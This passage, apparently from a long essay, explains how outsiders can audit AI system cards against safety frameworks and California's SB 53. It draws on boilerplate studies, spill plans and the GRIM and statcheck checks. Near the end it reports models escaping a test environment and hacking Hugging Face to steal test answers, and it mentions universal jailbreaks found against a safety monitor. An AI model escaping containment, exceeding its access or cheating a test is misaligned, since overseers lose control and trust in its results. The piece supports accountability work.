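When a report's risk section was more specific, trading volume was higher and share prices moved more in the three days around the filing. As a check, the researchers tested whether the specificity scores of reports filed in 2006 explained market reactions from 2001 to 2004, before the risk section was mandatory. They found no effect, which makes it less likely that specific writing was just a sign of some lasting feature of the company.

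They found a similar pattern among analysts at Morgan Stanley, who have to publish an optimistic and a pessimistic value for each share. The gap between the two values helped predict how far the price would later differ from the analyst's main forecast, but only for companies with more specific risk sections.

Companies with more to lose from revealing information to competitors wrote less specifically. AI developers have the same motive, so vague wording can reflect secrecy as well as carelessness.

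Hope and colleagues also describe how a US regulator challenged boilerplate without using software. The building-materials company Eagle Materials had warned that economic and market conditions might affect the value of its pension assets. The regulator's reviewer called this "too broad and generic" and said it wasn't clear why the risk was unique to the company. Readers can test a safety section in the same way by checking whether each sentence would still be true with another model's name in it.

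Readers may find a specific sentence reassuring even when it is false. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures* reports experiments in which more specific wording about the causes of a risk made people more willing to invest, because the uncertainty felt more knowable.

Both of these measures assess a report on its own or against other companies' reports. Comparing it with the same company's earlier reports gives a different kind of information. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared filings this way, using the complete history of quarterly and annual filings by American companies. It simulated buying shares in the companies that had changed their text least and betting against those that had changed it most. This strategy earned up to 1.88% a month (over 22% a year) beyond what standard models of risk would predict. Changes in annual reports also predicted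 later profits, news and bankruptcies. Prices did not react when the filings came out, which suggests that investors weren't comparing them with the old ones.

So unchanged text was, on average, a good sign. This is compatible with the findings on boilerplate, because boilerplate is text shared with other companies, while Cohen and colleagues measured text a company repeated from its own earlier reports. Unchanged text in a system card is less reassuring, because a new AI model is supposed to differ from the old one, while a cement company may have much the same business as last year. As with company reports, readers of system cards should probably look at the changes first, and many probably don't.

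Reuse also seems to build up over time. *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) found that between 1996 and 2013 American annual reports became longer, more repetitive and less specific, with more boilerplate and more text carried over from earlier years. System cards have also become much longer, but that alone doesn't show that they have become more repetitive or less specific, or that they reuse more text.

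### Walruses in the Gulf of Mexico

The best-known case of template reuse in safety documents comes from the oil industry. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers and started a large oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. A congressional committee then asked five companies (BP, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell) for their Gulf spill response plans. Each plan was more than 500 pages, and the same contractor had written all five.

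At the June 15 hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Edward Markey, said that the plans were "90 percent identical", but he didn't explain the calculation (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Drilling Down on America's Energy Future*, 2010). Henry Waxman, who chaired the full committee, read out a sentence from BP's plan and its counterpart from ExxonMobil's. Each company promised to assemble technical experts if nobody could stop the spill at its source. In the transcript, the two versions differ only in the company's name and one missing word, which amounts to two edits in 39 words and a three-word overlap of 31/42, or about 0.74.

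The shared sentence is uninformative but not false, and much of the other shared text may also have been true. The companies were drilling in the same sea under the same regulator and relied on the same spill-response contractor and the same stock of dispersant in Kiln, Mississippi, so five accurate plans would have had a lot in common. The overlap was still worth knowing about, because five companies that rely on one stockpile have less protection between them than five separate plans suggest.

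Four of the plans discussed protecting walruses, which was harder to defend because no walruses live in the Gulf. Markey said none had lived there for three million years. The plans also mentioned seals and sea lions, which don't live there either, according to a *Washington Post* report excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ). Three plans gave a phone number for Peter Lutz, a University of Miami wildlife expert who had died in 2005, four years before BP's plan.

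ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that the walruses came from a broader study of marine mammals used to prepare regional plans, and that regulations prescribed much of the content. He also called the walruses' inclusion an embarrassment. His account is plausible, and nothing about the walruses suggests anyone meant to deceive. James Mulva of ConocoPhillips said of the dead expert that the companies needed to update the plans more often.

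Finding these mistakes did not require all five plans. The Associated Press had already found the walruses and Lutz by examining BP's plans, in an analysis published by CBS News as *BP's Spill Contingency Plans Vastly Inadequate*. It also found wrong names and phone numbers for several marine specialists, and numbers no longer in service for offices that deal with stranded animals. A few phone calls would have revealed some of these errors. A specificity score would have made matters worse by counting Lutz's name and university in the plan's favor.

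BP's plan to protect walruses, which don't live in the Gulf, was harmless in itself but mattered because it suggested that nobody had read the plan with the Gulf in mind, including the officials who approved it. *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?*, by the campaign group PEER, drew that conclusion about BP's regulator. The 90% figure couldn't have shown this, because a carefully checked set of plans might have scored almost as high.

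The more dangerous claim was that BP could handle a spill of 250,000 barrels a day. By the time of the hearing, Markey put the leak at up to 40,000 barrels a day, of which BP was capturing about 15,000. Comparing documents could not have shown that BP's claim was wrong, but the plan's mention of walruses was a good reason to doubt the rest of it and test it.

### Has the system changed while the text has not?

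In both the spill plans and AI documents, copying becomes a fault when the thing described is different and the text is the same. The difference may be between two places, as with the walruses, or between two versions of a model. A checker can apply this test to a new model card in a few steps:

1. Line up the new card with the previous model's card, and remove the template and any required wording.
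2. List the passages that are the same or nearly the same.
3. Make a separate list of what has changed in the model or product, using the release announcement, technical reports and the product itself.
4. Mark every repeated passage that depends on something in the second list, and ask the developer about it.

Only the second step uses the similarity measures. In the invented card for Larkspur 2, the checker would mark the line about poor performance outside English, because it is a repeat and the new chatbot works well in thirty languages. If Larkspur 1 accepted only text, the entry "Text only" might be a leftover too, which would explain why it contradicts the line about photographs. But the checker would miss any change that isn't on the list in step 3, including the switched-off filter, which nobody outside the company knew about.

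A marked passage may also be true. A developer may have changed a model's training, rerun the tests, and found that an old weakness was still there. Repeating the old sentence would then be right, although adding the date of the new test would show readers that the claim had been rechecked.

The same test helps when developers share text for ordinary reasons, most commonly because the models are siblings. If a developer trains a small and a large model on the same data, one description of the data is accurate for both, but each model needs its own test scores. A sentence about training can apply to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but a sentence about refusals may not, because their safeguards differ.

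Changing legal wording can be a mistake. Chae and colleagues point out that the Apache and MIT licenses, which cover more than half of the 500 popular models they examined, require anyone who passes on the work to keep its copyright notices. DeepSeek's distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate a larger one) come under both the MIT license and the terms of the models they started from. A checker should remove legal text before calculating a score, then check separately that the license is correct.

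Required forms produce similarity as well. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a Model Documentation Form, and companies that use it will answer the same questions in the same order. McMillan-Major and colleagues argue that forms also help people who lack the time or experience to design their own documentation. They add that someone who uploads a dataset to Hugging Face may not have made it, and may lack some of the information needed to complete the form. Copying from an older source may be the best that person can do, but it would be better to tell readers that the text was copied.

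The same group warned that documentation can cause harm if nobody updates it when the dataset or model changes, and designed their cards to remain editable. Chae and colleagues proposed a stricter safety card, which calls for new tests when someone modifies a model and states that its findings apply only to one release. By that standard, reporting an unchanged safety result for a modified model is a fault even if the result is correct, because nobody has checked it.

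### What researchers have tried on AI documents

Most of this work has used cards on Hugging Face, which has enough documents to compare, many of them from known tools. One survey found template text there through exact matching. Chae and colleagues used sentence embeddings to find clusters of large developers' cards. These clusters are evidence of house styles, but they don't show which sentences were copied or whether those sentences had become false.

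*RiskRAG* (2025), which proposes a way to improve the risk sections of model cards, cites earlier research in which developers often found these sections ambiguous and short on specifics. The count of names and figures used for company filings would be easy to apply to these sections, though it would need extra categories, such as test names and model versions.

*AI Transparency Atlas* compared the documentation for Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, and found major differences in scope, structure and emphasis. For example, xAI concentrated on refusals and resistance to attack, while Meta gave more space to energy use and fine-tuning. The paper compared topics rather than wording, but its findings suggest that comparing one company's system card with another's would reveal little about copying. Comparing a company's card with its previous one looks much more promising.

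No published study seems to do this systematically for system cards or safety frameworks. Starting one wouldn't be hard, since companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have published many cards, and some safety frameworks have gone through several versions. Deciding which repeated passages were still true would be slow, and for many of them only the developer would know. Until someone does that for a reasonable sample, we won't know the precision and recall of these checks on system cards, and we'll have no good basis for choosing a score above which a card deserves a closer look.

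## Which errors can be found from a document alone?

A reader can find internal contradictions and impossible numbers with only the card and a calculator. This check misses a false claim about the system if the claim agrees with everything else in the card.

Researchers in psychology and privacy have run such programs on tens of thousands of documents. Their results are evidence of how many mistakes the programs find and how many false alarms they raise.

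### Six checks

| Check | Example of a warning | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 30 passes on 40 tasks, given as 77% | The percentage leaves out one broken task |
| Possible values | A score of 37.0% on 40 tasks | The model tried each task five times |
| Uncertainty range | A margin half the expected size | The writer gave a standard error instead |
| Table, text and chart | A bar labeled 50% is shorter than one labeled 47% | Someone typed the wrong label |
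| Summary and body | Risk is "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body | Someone updated only one of them |
| Names and dates | A card for Larkspur 2 describes Larkspur 1 | The writer was comparing the two |

A reader can check a document's arithmetic by adding up the parts of a total, or dividing the two counts behind a percentage, and comparing the result with the published figure. The check has to allow for rounding. For example, Liang and colleagues report that model cards for the 100 most downloaded models averaged 521 words, 1.35 times the average of 384 words for the top 1,000. The 1.35 may be right even though 521 divided by 384 is 1.36, because the unrounded averages could be 520.5 and 384.4, which give 1.354.

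The last three checks need little or no calculation. The reader compares every place where a document gives the same fact, such as a score or a release date. This is tedious in a system card, where those places may be hundreds of pages apart.

### Impossible scores

Some scores are impossible for a given number of attempts. If testers mark each of n tasks pass or fail, the score must be k/n, where k is the whole number of tasks the model passed. On 40 tasks with one attempt each, 14 passes give 35.0% and 15 give 37.5%, so 37.0% is impossible. But if the model tried each task five times, 37.0% is possible, because 74 passes in 200 attempts give exactly that score.

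Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, introduced this check for psychology, where researchers often average whole-number ratings. GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". For a percentage, it has four steps:

1. Multiply the score by the number of attempts: 0.370 × 40 = 14.8.
2. Round to the nearest whole number: 15.
3. Turn that number back into a percentage, with as many decimal places as the document uses: 15/40 = 37.5%.
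4. Compare it with the published score. Here 37.5% is not 37.0%, so the published score is impossible.

The check works best on small tests. With 40 attempts, only 41 of the roughly 1,000 one-decimal scores between 0% and 100% are possible, so a wrong score picked at random would have about a 96% chance of being impossible. With 500 attempts, about half of the scores are possible, since each is a multiple of 0.2 points. With 1,000 or more attempts, every score is possible and the check finds nothing. If the card gives only whole percentages, the check stops working at 100 attempts.

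Some of the most important safety tests have so few items that a reader can check whether a reported score is possible. OpenAI used a set of 20 recent software flaws to decide whether Astra had reached the Critical threshold. If the model gets one pass-or-fail attempt at each flaw, its score must be a multiple of 5%.

The GRIM test can also wrongly flag an average as impossible. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute over experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic treated each participant's score as a single whole-number rating and found several averages impossible. The researchers replied that each score combined two or three ratings, so the correct number to divide by was two or three times the number of participants. Some of the flagged averages were possible with that divisor.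 A checker would make the same mistake with a model's average score if they didn't know that the model had five attempts at each task.

The rule also fails for scores that include partial credit, because the total need not be a whole number, and for scores that average several categories of unequal size. Rounding can cause trouble too, because 5 passes out of 40 is 12.5%, which some software rounds to 12% and some to 13%. The commentary therefore recommends stating the assumptions with the result. A checker might write that "37.0% is impossible if the model had one pass-or-fail attempt at each of 40 tasks", so the developer knows what to confirm or correct.

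### Uncertainty ranges

A score from a limited number of attempts is only an estimate, so careful developers add a margin of error. For a pass-or-fail test with independent attempts, the usual 95% margin is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The 95% margin of error for a pass rate is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of attempts. For 74 passes in 200 attempts, the margin is 6.7 percentage points. If a card reports a 95% margin of 3.4 points for this result, the writer probably left out the 1.96, which gives the standard error instead.

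A margin of error larger than expected may mean that it was calculated carefully. If the 200 attempts are five tries at each of 40 tasks, they aren't independent, because a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again. In the extreme case, all five tries at each task have the same result, so the test provides only 40 independent results and the margin is about 15 points.

The formula also fails when a score is 0% or 100%. If a model refuses all 50 harmful requests in a test, the formula gives a margin of zero, but a better method gives a range from about 93% to 100%. A card that reported "100% ± 0" would make the test look far more conclusive than it was.

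Many ranges should also be centered on the estimate. Liang and colleagues estimate that new cards raised downloads by 29.0%, with a range from 10.6% to 47.5%. The midpoint of that range is 29.05%, so the estimate passes this check.

### Mistakes in studies of documentation

People who study AI documentation make these mistakes too. The preprint by Liang and colleagues has at least three.

One such error is in the share of models with a card, which the text gives as 44.2% instead of 42.8%. The higher figure would be correct for about 72,600 models rather than 74,970, so it may be left over from an earlier count.

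*GRIM* finds another error. The preprint reports that 39 of the top 100 cards (39.0%) had a filled limitations section, and that 89.2% of those sections contained disclaimers. That percentage is impossible for 39 sections, because 34 out of 39 is 87.2% and 35 out of 39 is 89.7%. The only total up to 39 that can give 89.2% is 37, with disclaimers in 33 sections. One program found the sections and another sorted their sentences by topic, so perhaps two sections had no sentences that the second program could use. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion that most of these sections contained disclaimers.

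The remaining mistake is in a comparison of section lengths for the top 1,000 cards. The preprint describes limitations sections as the longest, at 151 words on average, but gives a higher average, 168, for training sections, which it ranks second. Swapping the two numbers would fix the problem, so somebody may have typed them in the wrong order.

The group later published a journal version, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024). Anyone who finds a mistake in a preprint should check the later version before complaining, since reviewers or the researchers may have caught it.

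Conflicts between a summary and the main text are also common in papers with many authors. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way to present test results. The version online on June 9, 2026 reports 10 interviews and 101,843 results in the abstract, but 12 interviewees and 101,955 results in the introduction.

Both statements about the interviews could be true if some interviews included two people. Otherwise 12 is probably right, because the interviewees' labels run up to P5 and T7, for a total of 12. The number of results may have changed because the project draws on a growing collection. But the numbers of models and tests are the same in both places, so only part of the text seems to have changed. The difference of 112 results is about 0.1% of the total, and a later version may have fixed it.

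### What psychologists learned from automatic checking

Psychology papers usually report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size) and a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. The test statistic and degrees of freedom determine the p-value, so a program can recalculate it. Statcheck, a free program by Sacha Epskamp and Michèle Nuijten, finds results written in psychology's standard format and flags any p-value that doesn't match the recalculated one. It labels an inconsistency "gross" if the correction would move the p-value across 0.05, the usual cutoff for statistical significance.

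In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) ran the program on 30,717 articles and found readable results in 16,695. About half of these had at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight had a gross inconsistency.

The group also compared Statcheck with people who had checked 49 papers by hand. Statcheck read 67.5% of the results, missing most of those in tables and those with an extra number in the middle. It flagged 7.2% of the results it read, while the people had found errors in 4.3%. Part of the difference came from Statcheck's rule that "p = .000" is an error, since a p-value can't be exactly zero. Most of the rest came from 11 p-values that researchers had adjusted for good reason.

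The best-known criticism concerns such adjustments and comes from Thomas Schmidt, a psychologist whose papers the program flagged on a public website. *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (Schmidt, 2016) reports that only 4 of the program's 18 warnings about one paper were real mistakes, a precision of 22%. For another paper, only 1 of 17 warnings was right. Schmidt's group had corrected its p-values but, as is customary, had given the original degrees of freedom. If the group had wrongly left out the correction, the program would have flagged nothing.

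Nuijten (2018), in *statcheck*, put the program's overall accuracy at 96.2% to 99.9%. Schmidt used data from Nuijten's group to calculate a precision of 60.4% (29 of 48 warnings were correct) and a recall of 51.8% (it found 29 of an estimated 56 real inconsistencies). These figures are compatible because only about 5% of the tests were inconsistent, so a program that never raised a warning would be about 95% accurate but find no inconsistencies. Precision and recall are therefore much better measures than accuracy for any program that checks AI documents.

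Schmidt's criticism also contains a number that fails a simple check. It quotes Nuijten's group as having searched 37,717 articles and found a certain correction in nine of them, or 0.03%, but nine out of 37,717 is 0.02%. A total of 30,717 would give 0.03%, and it matches the sum of the article counts for the study's eight journals. The wrong number may come from an earlier version of the study.

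The dispute has continued in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker* (2024). The program is probably easiest to justify as a private check before publication. The publisher PsychOpen uses it this way and asks researchers to correct any inconsistencies. The people who ran the analysis can usually recognize a false alarm quickly, and it doesn't lead to a public accusation.

Statcheck also depends on psychology's standard format for reporting results. System cards have no equivalent, so a similar program would often have to guess how many tasks and attempts a score is based on. If developers wrote "37.0% (74 of 200 attempts)" instead of "37.0%", a simple program could check every such score in a card.

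### Contradictions in privacy policies

Contradictions between sentences are harder to detect than wrong numbers. *PolicyLint* (Andow, Mahmud and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that turns sentences in an app's privacy policy into short records of who collects or shares which data, and with whom. The program also learns which terms include others, such as that personal information includes email addresses. It then looks for conflicting records. For example, the policy for a popular recipe app promised not to collect personally identifiable information, but later said that the company might collect users' email addresses.

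PolicyLint found contradictions like this in 14.2% of 11,430 policies. Andow and colleagues checked 510 of the contradictions by hand and concluded that many were signs of misleading or otherwise faulty policies. They traced 59 contradictory policies to three templates, so template reuse can spread a contradiction to the policies of dozens of developers who didn't write it. When they contacted those responsible for contradictory policies, several fixed their policies.

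*PoliGraph* (2022), which presents a rival program, is much less favorable. The researchers behind it read all 86 contradictions that PolicyLint reported in their test set and judged 79 to be false alarms, for a precision of 8%. Many of the statements were about different things:

- A company may collect personal data to provide its service but not for advertising.
- It may collect data from adults but not from children.
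- It may share data with other companies but not sell it.

The group added these distinctions to its own program and used it to recheck 1,566 pairs of statements that PolicyLint had flagged across the full set of policies. The program still classified 211 pairs as contradictions, but only 53 (25.1%) were real. The main remaining problem was language the program didn't capture, such as conditions. For example, a company can truthfully state that it collects no personal data when people visit its site but does when they sign up.

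The two groups' results differ partly because they checked different samples. Andow and colleagues concentrated on a few types of contradiction that looked especially important. They also defined contradiction more broadly. If a policy states that no personal information is collected but mentions "anonymous identifiers", PolicyLint reports a contradiction, while the PoliGraph group considers the policy possibly misleading but not contradictory.

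In *Privacy Washing*, Brackin (2026) looks for pairs of statements that could both be true but together give a misleading impression, such as "we do not sell your personal information" and a description of sharing data with advertising partners. A panel of three language models confirmed at least one such pair in the policies of 15 of 123 companies (12.2%). Nobody has compared the panel's verdicts with those of human experts, so the precision is unknown. In a later run with different models, the share was 13.0% under the original rules and 20.3% after Brackin dropped one filter, so the result depends heavily on the settings. Brackin doesn't infer that any company meant to mislead.

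A program that checked system cards would face the same difficulties. A card might report a refusal rate of 98% in one place and 91% in another, but these figures contradict each other only if they are for the same model, on the same test, with the same safeguards. The joint card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would probably cause many false alarms because the two models have different safeguards.

### Mistakes in AI companies' charts and cards

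When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it showed a chart of how often its models behaved deceptively. For coding tasks, GPT-5's bar was labeled 50.0% but was shorter than the bar for an older model, o3, which was labeled 47.4%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the mistake a "mega chart screwup", and the company apologized.

Viewers of OpenAI's GPT-5 deception chart could see that the label and the bar didn't match, but they couldn't tell from the chart alone which was wrong. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* reported that the charts made GPT-5 look better at avoiding deception than it was. However, OpenAI's written announcement gave the deception rate as 16.5%, which fits the short bar. If that figure is right, the label made GPT-5 look worse than it was.

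Among the mistakes corrected in the system card change logs described earlier, a reader could have caught Anthropic's "low" risk rating, which conflicted with the body of the card. A reader probably couldn't have caught the mistakes behind the BenchCAD correction or Astra's revised health scores, because scores from a badly configured test can still be possible values, add up correctly and match the chart. So the mistakes that are easiest to find from the text are not always the most important ones.

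### Carelessness and dishonesty

Brown and Heathers looked at 260 psychology articles, of which 71 had numbers that GRIM could test. Thirty-six of those 71 had at least one apparently impossible number. Brown and Heathers asked for the data behind the 21 most worrying articles and received data or an explanation for nine. Outsiders to AI companies can rarely ask for the data behind suspicious numbers.

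All nine articles contained real reporting errors, and the causes identified were mostly mundane. Several research teams had given the wrong number of participants or overlooked missing answers. One had selected the wrong cells in a spreadsheet, so the average for one group became a data point in the other. Two of the articles needed extensive corrections. Some of the supposed errors in one article came from Brown and Heathers misreading it. The nine may not be typical of the 21, since anyone who had invented data would have a good reason not to share it.

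Long documents almost always contain some slips. Schmidt counted five typing mistakes among 720 numbers in the two flagged papers, a rate of about 0.7%. At that rate, a system card with 1,000 numbers would have about seven. Comparisons between cards should use mistakes per number checked, because a 300-page card can have more mistakes than a two-page card without having been written less carefully.

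A mistake in a published document shows that nobody caught it before publication. If it is in a headline result, or if there are many mistakes, readers have reason to doubt how carefully the developer checked the rest. One wrong digit in an appendix is weak evidence of careless checking.

The overall direction of many mistakes is more informative than any single mistake. Honest typing mistakes should help the writer about as often as they hurt. Nuijten and colleagues found that gross inconsistencies were more common among p-values reported as significant, which is usually the result researchers want. This could mean that some researchers adjusted their numbers, or that honest researchers recheck disappointing results and accept welcome ones. In AI, the "low" risk rating and probably the 50.0% label made the companies' models look worse, but two cases are far too few to establish a pattern.

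Related numbers can also help to explain a mistake. Suppose a card gives scores of 37.0% and 50.0% on two tests of 40 tasks each, with one attempt per task, and then gives their average. An average of 43.8% would suggest that the first score was really 37.5% and that someone mistyped it. An average of 43.5% would mean that someone had used the impossible 37.0% in the calculation. That makes a typing mistake in the final document less likely, but someone could have mistyped the score into a spreadsheet before averaging. The checker would need the test logs to find out.

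## Do system cards do what the company's safety framework promises?

A system card with no contradictions or arithmetic errors can still show that the company broke its own rules. To find out, a reader has to compare the card with the company's safety framework, which outsiders can do because both are usually public. Breaking the framework can also have legal consequences in California, where a law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

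### Turning a framework into a checklist

The checker starts by splitting the framework into separate promises. A promise can have a condition ("if the model can do X"), an action ("we will add safeguard Y") and a publication ("we will report Z"). The checker then looks for the matching passage in the card and gives each promise one of four marks:

- **Met:** the card describes the promised action or contains the promised information.
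- **Not met:** the card shows that the company did something else, or lacks information that the company promised to publish there.
- **No evidence:** the card doesn't cover the point, and the company never promised that it would.
- **Undecidable:** the framework's wording doesn't settle what would count as keeping the promise.

Suppose Larkspur, the invented chatbot company, has a framework with these promises about hacking:

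| Promise (invented example) | Passage in the card | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Test every model's hacking skills before release | A description of a test two weeks before release | Met |
| Publish the score in the card | "The model performed acceptably" | Not met |
| Train staff to respond to a theft of the model | Nothing | No evidence |
| Take appropriate steps to prevent theft | "We encrypt the model's weights" | Undecidable |

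Larkspur broke a promise by leaving the score out of the card. The card also omits the staff training, but Larkspur never promised to report on that. The missing score could also hide another breach. If Larkspur had promised to restrict access to any model that scored above 50%, nobody outside the company could tell whether that rule applied.

"Met" is a modest verdict, because the card's description could be false.

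The checker needs the version of the framework that was in force on the release date, and has to separate promises from predictions. For example, OpenAI wrote in its Preparedness Framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. If OpenAI didn't, its prediction would be wrong, but it wouldn't clearly have broken a promise.

Exceptions can also be several pages away from the rules they modify. The same framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first conclude that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. A reader who finds surprisingly weak safeguards in an OpenAI card should look for such an announcement before concluding that the company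 broke its rules.

### What California's law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that train general-purpose models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeds $500 million.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful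 human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments and the risks of using models inside the company. Under the law, the developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. It can also change its framework, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

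When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments under the framework, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took to follow the framework. A system card can serve as this summary. The developer may redact passages to protect trade secrets or security, but it must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years.

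SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks, either. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Because the exemption requires both, an honest but unreasonable claim could still break the law, and the state wouldn't have to prove deception.

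Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. They cover missing documents, unlawful statements, unreported safety incidents and failure to follow the framework. The penalty clause names only large developers, although the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk covers smaller ones too. Late amendments added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

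*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that it isn't clear what counts as a violation of a framework. The first public dispute over the law was about that question.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on February 5, 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, one level below Critical. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests. OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached that level, though the results didn't prove that it had.

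The Preparedness Framework lists four requirements for a model with High cyber capability:

| Requirement | Passage in the card | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Security controls that meet the High standard | A general description of access controls, monitoring and similar measures | No evidence that they meet the standard |
| Safeguards against misuse for external release | Safety training, automatic monitoring, action against abusive accounts and identity checks | Met, if OpenAI is right that they are sufficient |
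| Safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | Monitoring that OpenAI considers inadequate for a safeguards report | Disputed |
| Contributions to better cyberdefense | A program that gives defenders access to the model's advanced abilities | Met |

The passage on security controls in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card is a case of template reuse. It describes how OpenAI prevents the theft of "model weights used to power ChatGPT agent", a different product. OpenAI probably copied the sentence from an earlier card. The same controls may well protect GPT-5.3-Codex, but the sentence doesn't establish that.

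Marking a requirement "met" can prove little, as the safeguards against misuse show. Testers spent 1,375 hours attacking one part of the system, an automatic monitor, and found six complete "universal jailbreaks", methods that reliably get past a safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute found one in about ten hours. OpenAI argued that such methods are hard to discover and that its other protections would still catch the people using them. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An outsider can confirm that OpenAI described safeguards, but can't easily judge whether they are sufficient.

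The dispute is about misalignment, here meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. In the card's introduction, OpenAI writes that it is treating the model as High and "activating the associated safeguards". Much later, in a passage on internal use, it says that it monitors its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and that this doesn't prevent harm well enough to satisfy a safeguards report on internal risks.

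OpenAI then states that it had recently noticed an ambiguity in its framework. It had meant to require safeguards against misalignment only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough to cause severe harm, such as a major cyberattack. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

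The introduction contradicts the later passage if the "associated safeguards" include those against misalignment, but not if OpenAI's reading of the framework is right.

The framework gives OpenAI's reading some support. Its description of the cyber risks mentions a model's escape from OpenAI's controls only in conjunction with long-range autonomy. The requirements column is also headed "risk-specific", which could mean that each safeguard applies only where the matching risk exists.

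The stricter reading fits the text better, though. The requirement has its own condition, "large-scale internal deployment", and doesn't mention autonomy. Elsewhere, the framework lists a lack of autonomous capability as one of the arguments OpenAI can use to show that a misaligned model couldn't cause severe harm. This suggests that the requirement applies to every model with High cyber capability, and that OpenAI can satisfy it by showing in a safeguards report that the model isn't autonomous enough to cause such harm. An earlier LessWrong post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, also described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment.

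Even on OpenAI's reading, its evidence was thin. The company acknowledged that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a test of computer tasks. It also handled the two uncertainties in opposite ways, assuming that the model had High cyber capability because it couldn't rule this out, but that the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it. According to the same card, US government testers saw the model still making new findings after tens of hours of analysis. This casts some doubt on the assumption about autonomy, although sustained analysis isn't the same as running an attack without human direction.

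The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken both its framework and SB 53. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group contended that OpenAI couldn't show the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led tests of autonomous work. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous rule before the release.

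OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework and that the company was confident it complied with SB 53. A spokesperson said the model had gone through the full testing and governance process and had not shown long-range autonomy in the substitute tests. The company's internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

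OpenAI's good faith might not settle the legal question. SB 53's good-faith exception could protect the sentence about activating safeguards, but it covers only statements, not a failure to follow the framework. The Midas Project's case also assumes that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's official framework under the law at the time.

The argument about autonomy became harder to defend in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had broken out of an internal test environment and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that the models had apparently operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards against misalignment were now that a model clearly had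 long-range autonomy.

Several experts also thought that the models had reached the Critical level, at which the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified strong enough safeguards. Johnston agreed but saw room for dispute. The condition about finding unknown flaws requires flaws "of all severity levels", and it wasn't clear that those in the Hugging Face attack qualified. The condition about new kinds of attack doesn't contain that phrase. OpenAI didn't answer *Fortune*'s questions about the threshold. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a review with outside advisers, followed by a public technical report.

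### Risk tiers for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as its official framework under SB 53. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes four kinds of risk: cyber offense, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It sorts models into tiers 1 to 3.

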